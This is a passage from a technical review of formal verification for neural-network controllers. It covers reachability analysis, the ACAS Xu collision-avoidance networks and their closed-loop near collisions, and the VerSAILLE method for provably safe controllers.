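Engineers still have to find the barrier *b*, and they sometimes train a second network to do so. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) lists constructing a barrier as one of the main difficulties with such methods. Failing to find *b* does not show that the system is unsafe.

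### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Lin and colleagues instead start from the unsafe states and work backwards. They choose a function *l* that is zero or negative exactly on the unsafe states, typically the signed distance to the edge of the unsafe region, which is negative inside it. For a fixed controller, the value *V*(*x*) is the lowest *l* that a run from *x* reaches before the horizon under the worst permitted disturbances. A run from *x* can therefore reach an unsafe state in that time exactly when *V*(*x*) ≤ 0.

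Solving a differential equation backwards from the horizon gives *V* for all states at once, so engineers learn which starting states are safe instead of getting a single answer for a set chosen in advance. The calculation also finds the worst disturbances, which serve as a counterexample.

Lin and colleagues extend the method to controllers that perceive their surroundings imperfectly. They treat errors in the estimated state as another disturbance with a stated limit. For a rover steered by a network, they use a network verifier to bound the network's commands over all permitted errors, which gives a sound but conservative result.

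The main obstacle is the number of state variables. Standard solvers store *V* on a grid. With 100 values per variable, a system with three variables needs a million grid points, and a drone model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴. The standard method therefore works only for systems with a few variables.

### Why a finite horizon matters

Suppose the disturbance in the example can be as large as 1.1. The highest possible state is then 1.6 after one step, 1.9 after two and 2.05 after three. A safety proof with a horizon of two steps is correct, but the system can become unsafe on the third. An invariant or a barrier certificate would prove safety for all time, so neither can exist for this system.

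If the horizon is fixed at *T* steps and the plant equations are linear, the whole run is equivalent to one large ReLU network that repeats the controller and plant *T* times. If linear conditions also define the starting and unsafe states, a complete verifier can in principle decide whether any run reaches an unsafe state within *T* steps.

If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it stays safe. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this even for a plant that only returns the network's output as its next input. The proof uses programs with two whole-number counters. Each line adds one to a counter, subtracts one, or jumps to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether it ever reaches its last line.

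Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that executes one instruction per pass. Its three inputs are the current line number and the two counters, and its three outputs are their values after the instruction. The network has to recognise which line it is on, and ReLUs can do this. For a line number *p* and a particular line *k*, the expression

ReLU(*p* − *k* + 1) − 2·ReLU(*p* − *k*) + ReLU(*p* − *k* − 1)

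is 1 when *p* equals *k* and 0 for every other whole number. If the last line counts as the unsafe state, the system becomes unsafe exactly when the program finishes. An algorithm that could decide safety for every such system could therefore also decide whether any such program finishes, which is impossible. Six hidden layers, whole-number weights and a single starting state are enough for the proof.

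Schilling and Zimmermann also show that for a class of plants, including those that switch between linear rules, an algorithm can find any violation by checking one step after another, but the search never ends if the system is safe. For sufficiently complex plants, the problem was already known to be undecidable even without a controller.

As with the transformer result, the proof relies on numbers that can grow without limit. It does not rule out proofs for particular systems, and some of those proofs are easy, as the halving example shows.

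### What current tools can prove

The 12 benchmarks at ARCH-COMP 2026 have 23 variants. Between them, the tools settled 21, proving 14 claims and refuting seven. The results were almost the same as the year before, when *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covered five tools and the same benchmarks. The main change was speed, with JuliaReach cutting its time on one pendulum problem from 40 minutes to 14.

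Akinwande and colleagues tested their own tool, CLIPPER, on nine of these systems. CLIPPER joins all the steps of the loop into one graph, calculates linear bounds on it, and uses branch and bound when those bounds are too loose. It can split both the possible states at any step and the ReLUs in the controller. The ARCH-COMP results in the table are for continuous motion with a controller that acts at fixed intervals, while CLIPPER's are for a simplified plant that moves in discrete steps.

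| System | State variables | Hidden units in the network | Horizon | ARCH-COMP 2026 | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another | 6 | 100 | 50 steps (5 s) | Proved | Proved |
| Cart on a spring: stay in range | 4 | 300 | 20 steps (20 s) | Proved | Proved |
| Cart on a spring: reach a goal (two networks) | 4 | 60 each | 10 steps (5 s) | Both proved | Both false |
| Simple car reaching a goal | 4 | 500 | 50 steps (10 s) | Proved | Proved |
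| Single pendulum | 2 | 50 | 20 steps (1 s) | Proved | False |
| Airplane | 12 | 220 | 20 steps (2 s) | False | False |
| Rotating rigid body | 6 | 192 | 30 steps (3 s) | Proved | Proved |
| Drone reaching a set height | 12 | 192 | 50 steps (5 s) | Proved | Unknown |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 512 | 40 steps (40 s) | Unknown | Unknown |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle (two networks) | 4 | 128 each | 30 steps (6 s) | Both proved | Both proved |

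CLIPPER proved six of the eight claims that hold for the simplified plants. It also computed reachable sets for the four false claims, so Akinwande and colleagues count those as solved too, for a total of 10 out of 12. The next best tool, CORA, solved eight.

Three claims are true for continuous motion but false for the simplified plants. For the cart on a spring, the reason is visible in the equations. Leaving out a small effect from a rotating weight, the simplified plant updates the position *x* and speed *v* as

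*x*′ = *x* + *vδ* and *v*′ = *v* − *xδ*

It follows that *x*′² + *v*′² = (1 + *δ*²)(*x*² + *v*²). A real spring without friction keeps this sum constant, but with the benchmark's step of 0.5 s it grows by 25% per step, or about ninefold over ten steps, so the cart misses its goal.

The paper lists a time step of 1 s for the other cart task, in which the cart must stay within ±2. With that step length, the cart would leave the range on the third step whatever the network did. CLIPPER and several other tools report a proof, so they presumably used a shorter step.

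The pendulum's result also depends on how often the controller acts. Three tools proved the claim for a controller that updates its command every 0.05 s. The tool immrax uses the same network and pendulum equations but assumes continuous updates, and under that assumption a pendulum that starts in a permitted state can enter its required range too late.

Two ARCH-COMP benchmarks have not been fully solved. In one, a network balances a pole on a cart, acting every 0.02 s for 500 steps (10 s). CORA proved the claim only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its size, which leaves under 3% of the original set of starts. In the other, spacecraft docking, the permitted speed depends on the distance to the target, and Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to this nonlinear limit. The fastest permitted start is also very close to the limit, at 0.396 m/s against 0.403 m/s, so even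 slightly loose bounds cause a false alarm.

The contest's controllers have at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers, whereas verifiers have proved properties of far larger standalone networks, such as VGG-16. The difficulty often lies in the plant rather than the network. In tests on the nine systems, CLIPPER never selected a ReLU to split, and for the simple car its first pass found that only seven of the network's 500 ReLUs could switch between active and inactive.

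Training can make a controller easier to verify. In the obstacle benchmark, CORA took 412 s to prove the claim for a network with ordinary training and 2.3 s for one trained on whole sets of states at once.

Akinwande and colleagues also tried CLIPPER on emergency braking with a much larger network that takes images as input. A second network generates these images from the distance to the obstacle, so the proof covers only images that this generator can produce. Earlier researchers had divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and could not determine whether 3,868 of them were safe. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of those safe, but a simple calculation was enough for 1,105 of them, because the car would avoid the obstacle even if the network never braked.

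## Aircraft collision avoidance: what each kind of analysis found

Researchers have checked properties of the ACAS Xu networks, analysed the closed loop that contains them, and simulated millions of encounters. The property checks mostly succeeded, but the closed-loop analysis found collisions.

### From a lookup table to 45 networks

ACAS Xu belongs to ACAS X, a family of collision-avoidance systems developed with support from the US Federal Aviation Administration. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that these systems look up their advice in a table. Designers build the table by dividing the possible encounters into a grid and assigning a large penalty to a collision and small penalties to giving or reversing advice. They then calculate the expected penalty for each piece of advice at each grid point, working backwards from the moment of a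 possible collision and allowing for random movements by the other aircraft, the intruder. In flight, the system chooses the advice with the lowest expected penalty.

An early ACAS Xu table stored scores for five pieces of advice at each of 120 million grid points. It took up more than 2 GB, which may be too much for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 networks to approximate it, one for each combination of the previous advice (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values). According to *Reluplex*, the networks need less than 3 MB. Their advice includes weak turns of 1.5° per second and strong turns of 3° per second.

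The networks are a research benchmark, not the fielded system. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe compression with networks as recent research, while the logic that regulators have accepted for ACAS X uses tables. The full ACAS Xu design also gives vertical advice, which these networks do not. According to the reference list of *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), the official ACAS Xu standard dates from December 2020, more than three years after *Reluplex* introduced the benchmark.

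### What the property checks found

*Reluplex* reports 171 checks of ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" is not the worst option | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3. Intruder directly ahead and approaching: some turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
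| 4. Slower intruder directly ahead and moving away: some turn | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
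| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": strong left | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10. Intruder far away, on another network: "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **171** | **130** | **36** | **5** |

All but one of the refutations concern property 2, and the researchers later decided that the behaviour violating it was acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so when that advice was a turn, "clear of conflict" can score worst even if the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8 was a real fault, because the network's output for that input differed from the table's. Simulations had already shown it, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

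*Reluplex* also tested the local robustness of one network around five points. Around three of them, the advice stayed the same out to the largest distance tested. Around the other two, it changed within half that distance.

The proof of property 6 alone took about 50 hours. VNN-COMP's 186 ACAS Xu problems cover the first four properties on all 45 networks and include the five problems that *Reluplex* could not decide. Ladner and colleagues report that the property holds in 139 of the 186 problems and is false in the other 47.

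Six of the ten properties (1, 2, 6, 7, 8 and 10) mainly guard against unnecessary or inconsistent advice. The other four require a turn, but only when the aircraft are at most 7,000 ft apart. Property 5 applies only when the aircraft are 250 to 400 ft apart with no vertical separation left. That is already a near mid-air collision, which aviation authorities define as a separation of less than 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. *Reluplex* did not verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and left that to later work.

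### Searching backwards from a near collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tried to prove that two aircraft that start more than 60,760 ft (18.5 km) apart never come within 500 ft of each other horizontally once they lose vertical separation.

The model makes the favourable assumptions that sensors are perfect, the controlled aircraft follows each turn command exactly and immediately, and the intruder flies straight. Each aircraft keeps a constant speed, between 100 and 1,200 ft/s for the controlled aircraft and up to 1,200 ft/s for the intruder. They either fly at the same altitude or lose vertical separation at a steady rate. The networks update their advice once a second.

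These assumptions affect proofs and counterexamples differently. A real intruder may fly straight, so a collision found in this model is also possible in a more realistic model that includes straight flight. A safety proof for this model does not establish safety in the more realistic one, because a real intruder may also turn.

Bak and Tran made the problem finite by changing the controller. Before each network runs, software rounds the relative position, heading and speeds to the middle of a grid cell. The aircraft still move continuously, but the networks receive only a finite number of different inputs. A verifier can run the networks on each of these inputs instead of analysing their ReLUs. This works for any type of network, but only if it has few input variables.

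The search starts from the unsafe states, which cover a much smaller area than the possible starting positions:

1. Divide the unsafe states into small pieces, each with a narrow range of positions, headings and speeds. Pair each piece with every piece of advice that could have led to it.
2. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier. This calculation is exact because the turn rate is known and the motion can be reversed.
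3. Find the grid cells that contain these earlier states, and run the networks on them. Keep only the cells where a network gives the advice assumed in step 2.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the states that remain.

If no states remain, the system cannot reach that unsafe piece. If the search reaches a state where the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, it has found a path from a permitted starting state to a near collision.

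Such a path might exist only because of the rounding, so Bak and Tran rerun it from the same start with the original networks. If the aircraft stay apart, Bak and Tran make the grid finer and search again. They prove that this process eventually either finds a collision that occurs under the original networks or proves the rounded system safe.

### Collisions with the original networks

The first search used cells of 500 ft, 100 ft/s and 1.5°, which divided the unsafe states into 1,267,200 pieces. On a server with 128 virtual processors, it usually took less than a minute to find a start that also led to a near collision with the original networks. The table gives four examples, including two from later searches:

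| Own speed | Intruder's speed | Altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 ft/s | 1,113 ft/s | Same | The aircraft began turning as soon as the intruder came into range, but was too slow to get away |
| 114 ft/s | 1,100 ft/s | Same | The aircraft turned into the path of an intruder that would have missed it |
| 964 ft/s | 1,198 ft/s | Vertical separation lost after 75 s | The aircraft kept turning right in the final seconds, which may have caused the near collision |
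| 111 ft/s | 390 ft/s | Same | The advice switched from weak left to strong right shortly before the near collision |

In the second case, the intruder approached from behind. The positions and speeds that Bak and Tran list imply that, if both had flown straight, it would have crossed behind the aircraft and passed more than 4,000 ft away. Instead, the networks advised right turns for 54 consecutive seconds. The aircraft turned almost 90° and ended up about 250 ft from the intruder.

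The fourth case probably results from how the inputs represent angles. The direction to the intruder runs from −180° to 180°, and both ends mean "directly behind". When the intruder crossed directly behind the other aircraft, the input jumped from one end of the range to the other, although their relative position had hardly changed. A local robustness check around −179.9° would not cover 179.9°, because the two numbers are far apart.

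None of the ten properties applies at any moment of the first three runs. In the first two, the aircraft flies at less than 150 ft/s, and only properties 5, 6, 7 and 9 cover speeds that low. But properties 5 and 9 require a much slower intruder, property 6 requires almost exactly opposite headings, and property 7 concerns a network that these runs never use. These near collisions would therefore still happen even if all ten properties held for every network.

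More properties of the same kind would not necessarily help. In the second case, each command changes the heading by only 1.5° to 3°, and the danger comes from the sequence of turns. A useful property would have to identify which turns lead towards a collision, and that depends on how both aircraft move.

Bak and Tran ran these encounters with the networks but not with the original table, so their results do not show whether the compression caused the faults. In the first case, a better approximation might not have helped, because the aircraft turned as soon as the system allowed it. Bak and Tran suggest retraining the networks to work at a longer range, or adding "do not turn" as a sixth piece of advice.

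### A safety proof for the rounded system

Many of the near collisions involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried limiting the aircraft's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 ft/s. The intruder could still fly at any speed up to 1,200 ft/s. With cells of 250 ft, 50 ft/s and 1.5°, they proved the rounded system safe in about 32 minutes by checking 3.7 million cases.

When they lowered the speed range to 950–1,000 ft/s, the proof failed, and finer grids led to the near collision at 964.1 ft/s. That speed is outside the proved range, so the two results are consistent. The aircraft are 498.5 ft apart when they lose vertical separation, which violates the 500 ft limit by only 1.5 ft.

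The proof does not cover the original networks, because they can give different advice from the rounded system. Suppose a network should advise a turn but wrongly advises "clear of conflict" when the distance is between 10,010 and 10,090 ft. The rounded system treats every distance from 10,000 to 10,250 ft as 10,125 ft, where the network's advice is correct. It never runs the network in the faulty range, so the proof cannot detect the fault. A finer grid leaves less room for such faults, but a safety proof at any grid size still applies only to the rounded system.

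One solution is to install the rounding software in the aircraft, so that it flies with the rounded system. Bak and Tran suggest that this could make certification easier, though performance would usually be slightly worse. The controller would then behave like a large lookup table again, but with the table's contents stored as network weights.

Even for the rounded system, the proof checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second, so two aircraft approaching each other at 2,000 ft/s can cross the 1,000 ft unsafe zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

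### What simulation found

Developers usually evaluate collision-avoidance systems by simulation. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe a common measure, the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. An earlier analysis estimated that equipping one of two aircraft with TCAS, the system now required on large airliners, reduces the risk of a collision about eightfold.

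A system can have a good risk ratio and still cause some collisions, if it prevents many more. In Bak and Tran's second case, the system causes a collision. To judge how much this matters, regulators would need to know how often such encounters occur in real traffic, which the backward search does not estimate.

Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation finds the faults. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters for each type of flight, choosing the starting angles and speeds evenly from the whole operating range:

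| | Same altitude | Changing vertical separation |
|---|---|---|
| Average near collisions per 1.5 million runs | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Highest own speed in a simulated near collision | 452 ft/s | 343 ft/s |
| Highest own speed in a near collision found by the backward search | 882 ft/s | 964 ft/s |

A developer who ran one batch with changing vertical separation would probably see no near collisions. The simulations also made the dangerous speed range look much smaller than it is. These rates are not estimates of the risk in real traffic, where some combinations of speed and direction are far more common than others.

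Other simulation methods concentrate on rare events. Katz, Moss and colleagues describe importance sampling, which generates dangerous encounters more often and then corrects the estimated probability. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm searches for the most likely failures. Both find more failures than random simulation, but neither can prove that no failures exist.

### Other closed-loop studies

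In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues used forward reachable sets to analyse ten chosen encounters with the original networks, and found all ten safe. This does not conflict with Bak and Tran's result, because each proof covers only a small set of starting positions. In one encounter, the tool ran out of memory when the position could vary in two directions, so the researchers varied only one coordinate.

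An earlier group had proved a similar but simpler system safe, with networks half as wide and both aircraft flying at fixed speeds of about 200 ft/s. That analysis could allow for sensor errors and pilot delay, but it took 227 hours of processor time. At the same speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute, without allowing for errors or delay.

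In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) proposed eight closed-loop problems of increasing difficulty. The easiest vary one or two quantities, such as the starting position or the two speeds. The hardest covers the whole operating range, and they considered it too hard for the tools available in 2023. They also proposed versions with sensor errors of 100 ft, imprecise turns, delays of up to a quarter of a second, and a detailed model of an F-16 fighter aircraft with 16 state variables.

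Their simulation results depended heavily on the assumption that the intruder flies straight. When they sampled the whole operating range at a single altitude, near collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as common with an intruder that turned constantly as with one that flew straight. Sheikhi and Bak note that the system is clearly unsafe if the intruder is faster and keeps turning towards the aircraft. A safety specification that allows every possible intruder is therefore impossible to satisfy, so a useful one has to limit how the intruder may fly.

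## Network properties that imply system safety

Aircraft could still collide even if all ten ACAS Xu properties held, because the properties do not account for how the aircraft move. Engineers can instead use the plant equations to work out what each command must achieve in one step, and require the network's commands to achieve it. A proof that the network meets this requirement also implies that the system is safe.

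### Deriving the property for a braking car

Take the earlier car, which approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at *B* = 5 m/s². Let *p* be the gap, *v* the speed and *T* = 1 s the control period, the longest time between two decisions. Stopping takes a distance of *v*²/(2*B*), so the car can still stop in time if

*p* > *v*²/(2*B*)

Let *S* be the set of states that meet this condition. Full braking for *t* seconds lowers the speed to *v* − *Bt* and the gap to *p* − *vt* + *Bt*²/2. This leaves *p* − *v*²/(2*B*) unchanged, because the terms containing *t* cancel. A car in *S* that brakes fully therefore stays in *S*.

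Coasting for one period leaves the speed unchanged and lowers the gap to *p* − *vT*. The car is still in *S* afterwards only if

*p* − *vT* > *v*²/(2*B*)

At 20 m/s, stopping takes 40 m and a second of coasting uses up 20 m, so the car may coast only if the gap is above 60 m. If the car brakes at a constant rate *a* between 0 and *B* and is still moving at the end of the period, the same calculation gives

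*p* > *v*²/(2*B*) + (1 − *a*/*B*)(*vT* − *aT*²/2)

The table shows how large the gap must be before each command is allowed:

| Command for the next second | At 10 m/s | At 20 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking (5 m/s²) | Above 10 m | Above 40 m | Above 90 m |
| Half braking (2.5 m/s²) | Above 14.4 m | Above 49.4 m | Above 104.4 m |
| Coasting | Above 20 m | Above 60 m | Above 120 m |

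Such a rule is a control envelope: it lists, for each state, every action already proved safe. For a network that chooses only between coasting and full braking, the envelope gives this property:

for every *p* and *v*: if *p* > *v*²/(2*B*) and *p* − *vT* ≤ *v*²/(2*B*), then the network commands full braking

The property concerns a single evaluation of the network, but safety for all time follows from it by induction:

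1. The car starts in *S*.
2. Suppose the car is in *S* when the network makes a decision. If the network brakes, the car stays in *S*. If it coasts, the property guarantees that *p* − *vT* > *v*²/(2*B*), so the car is in *S* at the next decision too.
3. The car is therefore in *S* at every decision. It is also in *S* between decisions, because coasting for less than a full period uses up less of the gap.

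Every state in *S* has a positive gap, so the car never hits the obstacle, however long it drives. The argument still works if the brakes are stronger than *B* or the network runs more often than once every *T* seconds. It fails if the brakes are weaker, the obstacle moves towards the car, or the network receives a wrong gap or speed.

The property requires nothing outside *S*, where no controller could prevent a collision. Inside *S*, the required gap depends on the speed, unlike in the earlier property "full braking at every gap up to 10 m". A network that brakes at gaps of 60 m or less, whatever the speed, satisfies the new property at speeds up to 20 m/s but violates it at 25 m/s, where the car may coast only at gaps above 87.5 m.

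The property must hold from every state in *S*, so a counterexample may be a state that the car never reaches from its actual starting states.

### VerSAILLE: from a safe envelope to a safe network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn this kind of argument into a general method called VerSAILLE. Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion. Its central kind of statement looks like this:

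start → [(controller; plant)\*] safe

The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The formula therefore means that if the start condition holds, the safety condition holds after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and then the plant moves. The plant part contains differential equations, so the proof also covers the motion between decisions.

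The method has four steps:

1. Engineers prove in this logic that a control envelope is safe, using an invariant such as *S*. They can write the proof with the theorem prover KeYmaera X or take one from earlier research.
2. A technique called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula about a state and a command. If the formula is true, the envelope allows that command in that state.
3. A network verifier searches the invariant for a state in which the network's command makes the formula false.
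4. If the answer is UNSAT, a theorem guarantees that the system stays safe for all time with the network in place of the envelope.

To state the theorem in the logic, Teuber and colleagues represent the network as a small program that picks an arbitrary command and continues only if this command equals the network's output. The proof then uses the same induction as for the car. If the current state is in the invariant, the envelope allows the network's command, so the next state is one that the envelope could also have produced and is also in the invariant.

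Engineers do the proof about the plant only once. After retraining the network, they repeat only step 3.

### Why the query is nonlinear

The condition *p* > *v*²/(2*B*) is quadratic in speed, and most verifiers accept only linear conditions. Engineers can sometimes replace it with a stricter linear one. For speeds up to 20 m/s, *v*²/(2*B*) + *vT* is never more than 3*v*, so it is enough to prove that the network brakes fully whenever *p* ≤ 3*v*. Any ordinary verifier can check this, but some safe networks fail it. At 10 m/s, for example, the network must brake fully at 30 m, although coasting is safe above 20 m.

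Mosaic, the second part of Teuber and colleagues' work, keeps the exact condition. It first encloses each curve between straight lines. For example, between 0 and 20 m/s, *v*²/10 lies between 2*v* − 10 and 2*v*. Mosaic then divides the inputs into non-overlapping regions, each of which gives a linear query that an ordinary verifier can handle. For the aircraft networks described below, expanding every "and" and "or" could produce up to 39 trillion queries, whereas Mosaic needed about 19,000.

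The straight lines can cause false alarms. A car 35 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s satisfies *p* > 2*v* − 10 but is not in *S*, so the network's output there does not matter. To eliminate such cases, Mosaic takes the region around a counterexample in which each ReLU stays active or stays inactive. The network is linear in that region, so one linear formula can replace it, and a solver can check the original curved conditions exactly. The solver's problem has only as many variables as the network has inputs, however large the network is. There are finitely many such regions, so Mosaic is complete as well as sound for ReLU networks and polynomial conditions.

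Ladner and colleagues included a nonlinear cruise-control benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026. Only the new version of VNN-LIB can express its 50 problems. α,β-CROWN, a general-purpose verifier, scored highest on the benchmark, so nonlinear queries no longer require a specialised tool.

### Results for cruise control

In the cruise-control test, a car follows another moving at constant speed. The network receives the gap and the relative speed and chooses an acceleration at least every 0.1 s. The maximum braking is 100. If the units are metres and seconds, this is about ten times the acceleration due to gravity, so the numbers do not describe a real car.

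Checking one network took between 47 and 300 seconds. A network with four layers of 64 ReLUs chose unsafe actions on about 3% of its inputs, and simulations from those inputs led to crashes. Teuber and colleagues retrained it, starting about 13% of the training runs inside regions where the verifier had found counterexamples. After two rounds, the verifier proved the property everywhere except at gaps below 0.08 with a relative speed close to zero. A run that starts elsewhere might enter this region, so safety for all time also requires a backup controller that brakes there.

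Teuber and colleagues also tried four tools that compute forward reachable sets. Only one proved anything. It took 711 s to show that the system is safe for 0.1 s from 0.009% of the states. Their own tool needed 124 s to check the retrained network over the whole range. The comparison favours VerSAILLE because somebody had already found and proved the invariant, but it does show how much work a known invariant saves.

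### Results for vertical collision avoidance

The larger test used networks that give vertical advice, such as "climb at 1,500 ft/min or more", rather than the turns of the ACAS Xu benchmark. Each network has 270 ReLUs, and the previous advice determines which one runs. Earlier researchers had proved a control envelope for this problem, and Teuber and colleagues checked eight networks against it for an intruder in level flight:

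| Previous advice | Result | Time | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Proved | 21 min | 0 |
| Do not descend | Proved | 17 min | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.5 h | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 5.2 h | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.1 h | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.9 h | 11,323 |
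| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 3.7 h | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min or more | Refuted | 4.5 h | 7,846 |

The long times are for finding every counterexample. Finding the first one took between 2 and 83 minutes. In one counterexample, an aircraft that has been told to climb is then told to descend, and comes too close to the intruder six seconds later.

The two proofs leave out the advice "clear of conflict", and a partial search found counterexamples for both networks when the intruder was climbing or descending. The system also switches networks as the advice changes, so a flight can begin with a network whose property was proved and continue with one whose property was refuted. The theorem would apply to the whole system only if every network in the loop satisfied its property.

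### A network that passed every test

*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) applies the method to a car following another on a highway, where both cars can brake. The invariant requires their stopping positions to be at least a car's length apart, even if the front car brakes as hard as possible and the following car has only its weakest guaranteed braking.

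They trained two networks, and the verifier found counterexamples for both. The first network's training rarely included hard braking by the car in front. In the second network's training, other cars began an emergency stop with a probability of 15% at each step. The second network had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs in which the car in front braked hard, but the verifier found 11,059 regions with counterexamples. Simulations that started from them produced 8,713 crashes under the same kind of braking.

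In 40 of those cases, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start, which the proof in KeYmaera X rules out. These crashes occurred because the simulator calculates motion in steps, and they disappeared with finer steps. The crash caused by the network remained in almost all cases.

### Training a second network as the certificate

VerSAILLE needs an invariant that has already been proven. If none is known, engineers can train a second network to act as a barrier certificate or Lyapunov function. A Lyapunov function is zero at a target state, positive elsewhere, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. It shows that the system settles at the target, and the set of all states where its value is below a fixed limit is an invariant.

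The earlier example with the next state 0.5*x* + *d*, where *d* is between −0.9 and 0.9, shows what a network verifier then has to check. Its barrier, max(0, |*x*| − 1.8), is itself a small ReLU network:

*b*(*x*) = ReLU(*x* − 1.8) + ReLU(−*x* − 1.8)

One query is satisfied by any *x* and *d* with *b*(0.5*x* + *d*) > *b*(*x*), meaning a step that increases the barrier. Another is satisfied by any unsafe state, one beyond ±2, where *b* is zero. Both are UNSAT. The first query needs a single network that takes *x* and *d* as inputs and contains the plant equation and two copies of *b*.

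The files in the cersyve benchmark have this form and include the controller. They cover nine control tasks with two to six state variables. The verifier must prove two inequalities over the whole of a bounded state space. The first means that the certificate never accepts a state that breaks the task's constraints, and the second means that no step leads from an accepted state to one that isn't accepted.

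The LSNC benchmark checks a Lyapunov function for a drone that moves in two dimensions. Each problem covers a ring of states where the function's value lies between two limits. The drone's equations of motion contain sines and cosines, so the benchmark uses a small ReLU network trained to approximate them. A proof therefore applies to a drone that moves as this network predicts. It applies to the original equations only if someone bounds the approximation error and the Lyapunov inequalities hold by a large enough margin to cover it.

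At VNN-COMP 2026, at least one tool solved every problem in both benchmarks by proving or refuting the inequalities. Continuous motion is harder to verify. Teuber and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody had verified a learned barrier in continuous time for anything more complex than a simple linear controller.

### Perception contracts

The braking proof assumes that the network receives the true gap as input. If a camera system estimates the gap instead, the proof needs a limit on the estimate's error. Suppose the estimate is never more than 5 m too high. A controller that coasts at 20 m/s only when the estimate is above 65 m then never coasts at that speed when the true gap is 60 m or less, so the induction still works.

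A perception contract states such a limit precisely. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write *h*(*x*, *e*) for the estimate that the vision system produces in state *x* and environment *e*, which includes the weather and the light. The contract gives a set *M*(*x*) of permitted estimates for each state. It must meet two conditions for every state *x* in an invariant *R*:

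- **Conformance:** in every permitted environment *e*, the estimate *h*(*x*, *e*) is in *M*(*x*).
- **Correctness:** whichever estimate in *M*(*x*) the controller receives, its command keeps the system in *R*.

Together, these conditions imply that the system never leaves *R*. The second concerns only the controller and the plant, so engineers can prove it with the methods already described. The first concerns camera images, and no formula specifies which images a given state can produce. Researchers therefore estimate the error from data and test whether new data stays within the limit, which makes the system proof conditional on a measurement. If the fog is thicker than in any of the data, the estimate may fall outside *M*(*x*), and the proof no longer guarantees anything about the car's behavior.

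Miao and colleagues learned a contract for the vision system from data and used it in reverse while the car was driving. Given an estimate from the vision system, their software works out which states could have produced it and has the controller act on the most dangerous of them. In 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios where the original system was unsafe, this correction kept the car safe in 33. They think the other 12 may have failed because the learned contract did not match the vision system's real behaviour. The correction added an average of 2.8% to the time a car needed to complete a corrected scenario.

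### The embedding gap

The embedding gap between everyday units and a network's rescaled numbers also means that a proof about the network is not enough to prove a property of the system. Cordeiro and colleagues write the full calculation as *u*(*f*(*e*(*x*))), where *e* converts physical quantities into the network's inputs, *f* is the network, and *u* converts its outputs back into physical quantities. A system proof needs a property of the whole calculation, but a verifier analyses only *f*.

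Suppose the braking network receives the gap divided by 100 and the speed divided by 40. If *p̂* and *v̂* are the rescaled values, the condition for coasting becomes

*p̂* > 1.6*v̂*² + 0.4*v̂*

At 20 m/s, *v̂* is 0.5 and the limit is 0.6, which is the correct 60 m. An engineer who put the rescaled numbers into *p* − *vT* > *v*²/(2*B*) without converting the formula would get a limit of 0.525, or 52.5 m. A verifier could correctly prove that a network satisfies this wrong property, and the network could still coast at 55 m. One second later, the car would have 35 m left and need 40 m to stop, so it would hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s.

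The outputs need the same care, because the highway network scores three actions instead of outputting an acceleration. Other software turns the highest-scoring action into an engine or brake command. Prebet and colleagues stated their assumptions about that software and used KeYmaera X to prove that, under these assumptions, the simpler formula they gave to the network verifier is equivalent to the one the safety theorem requires.

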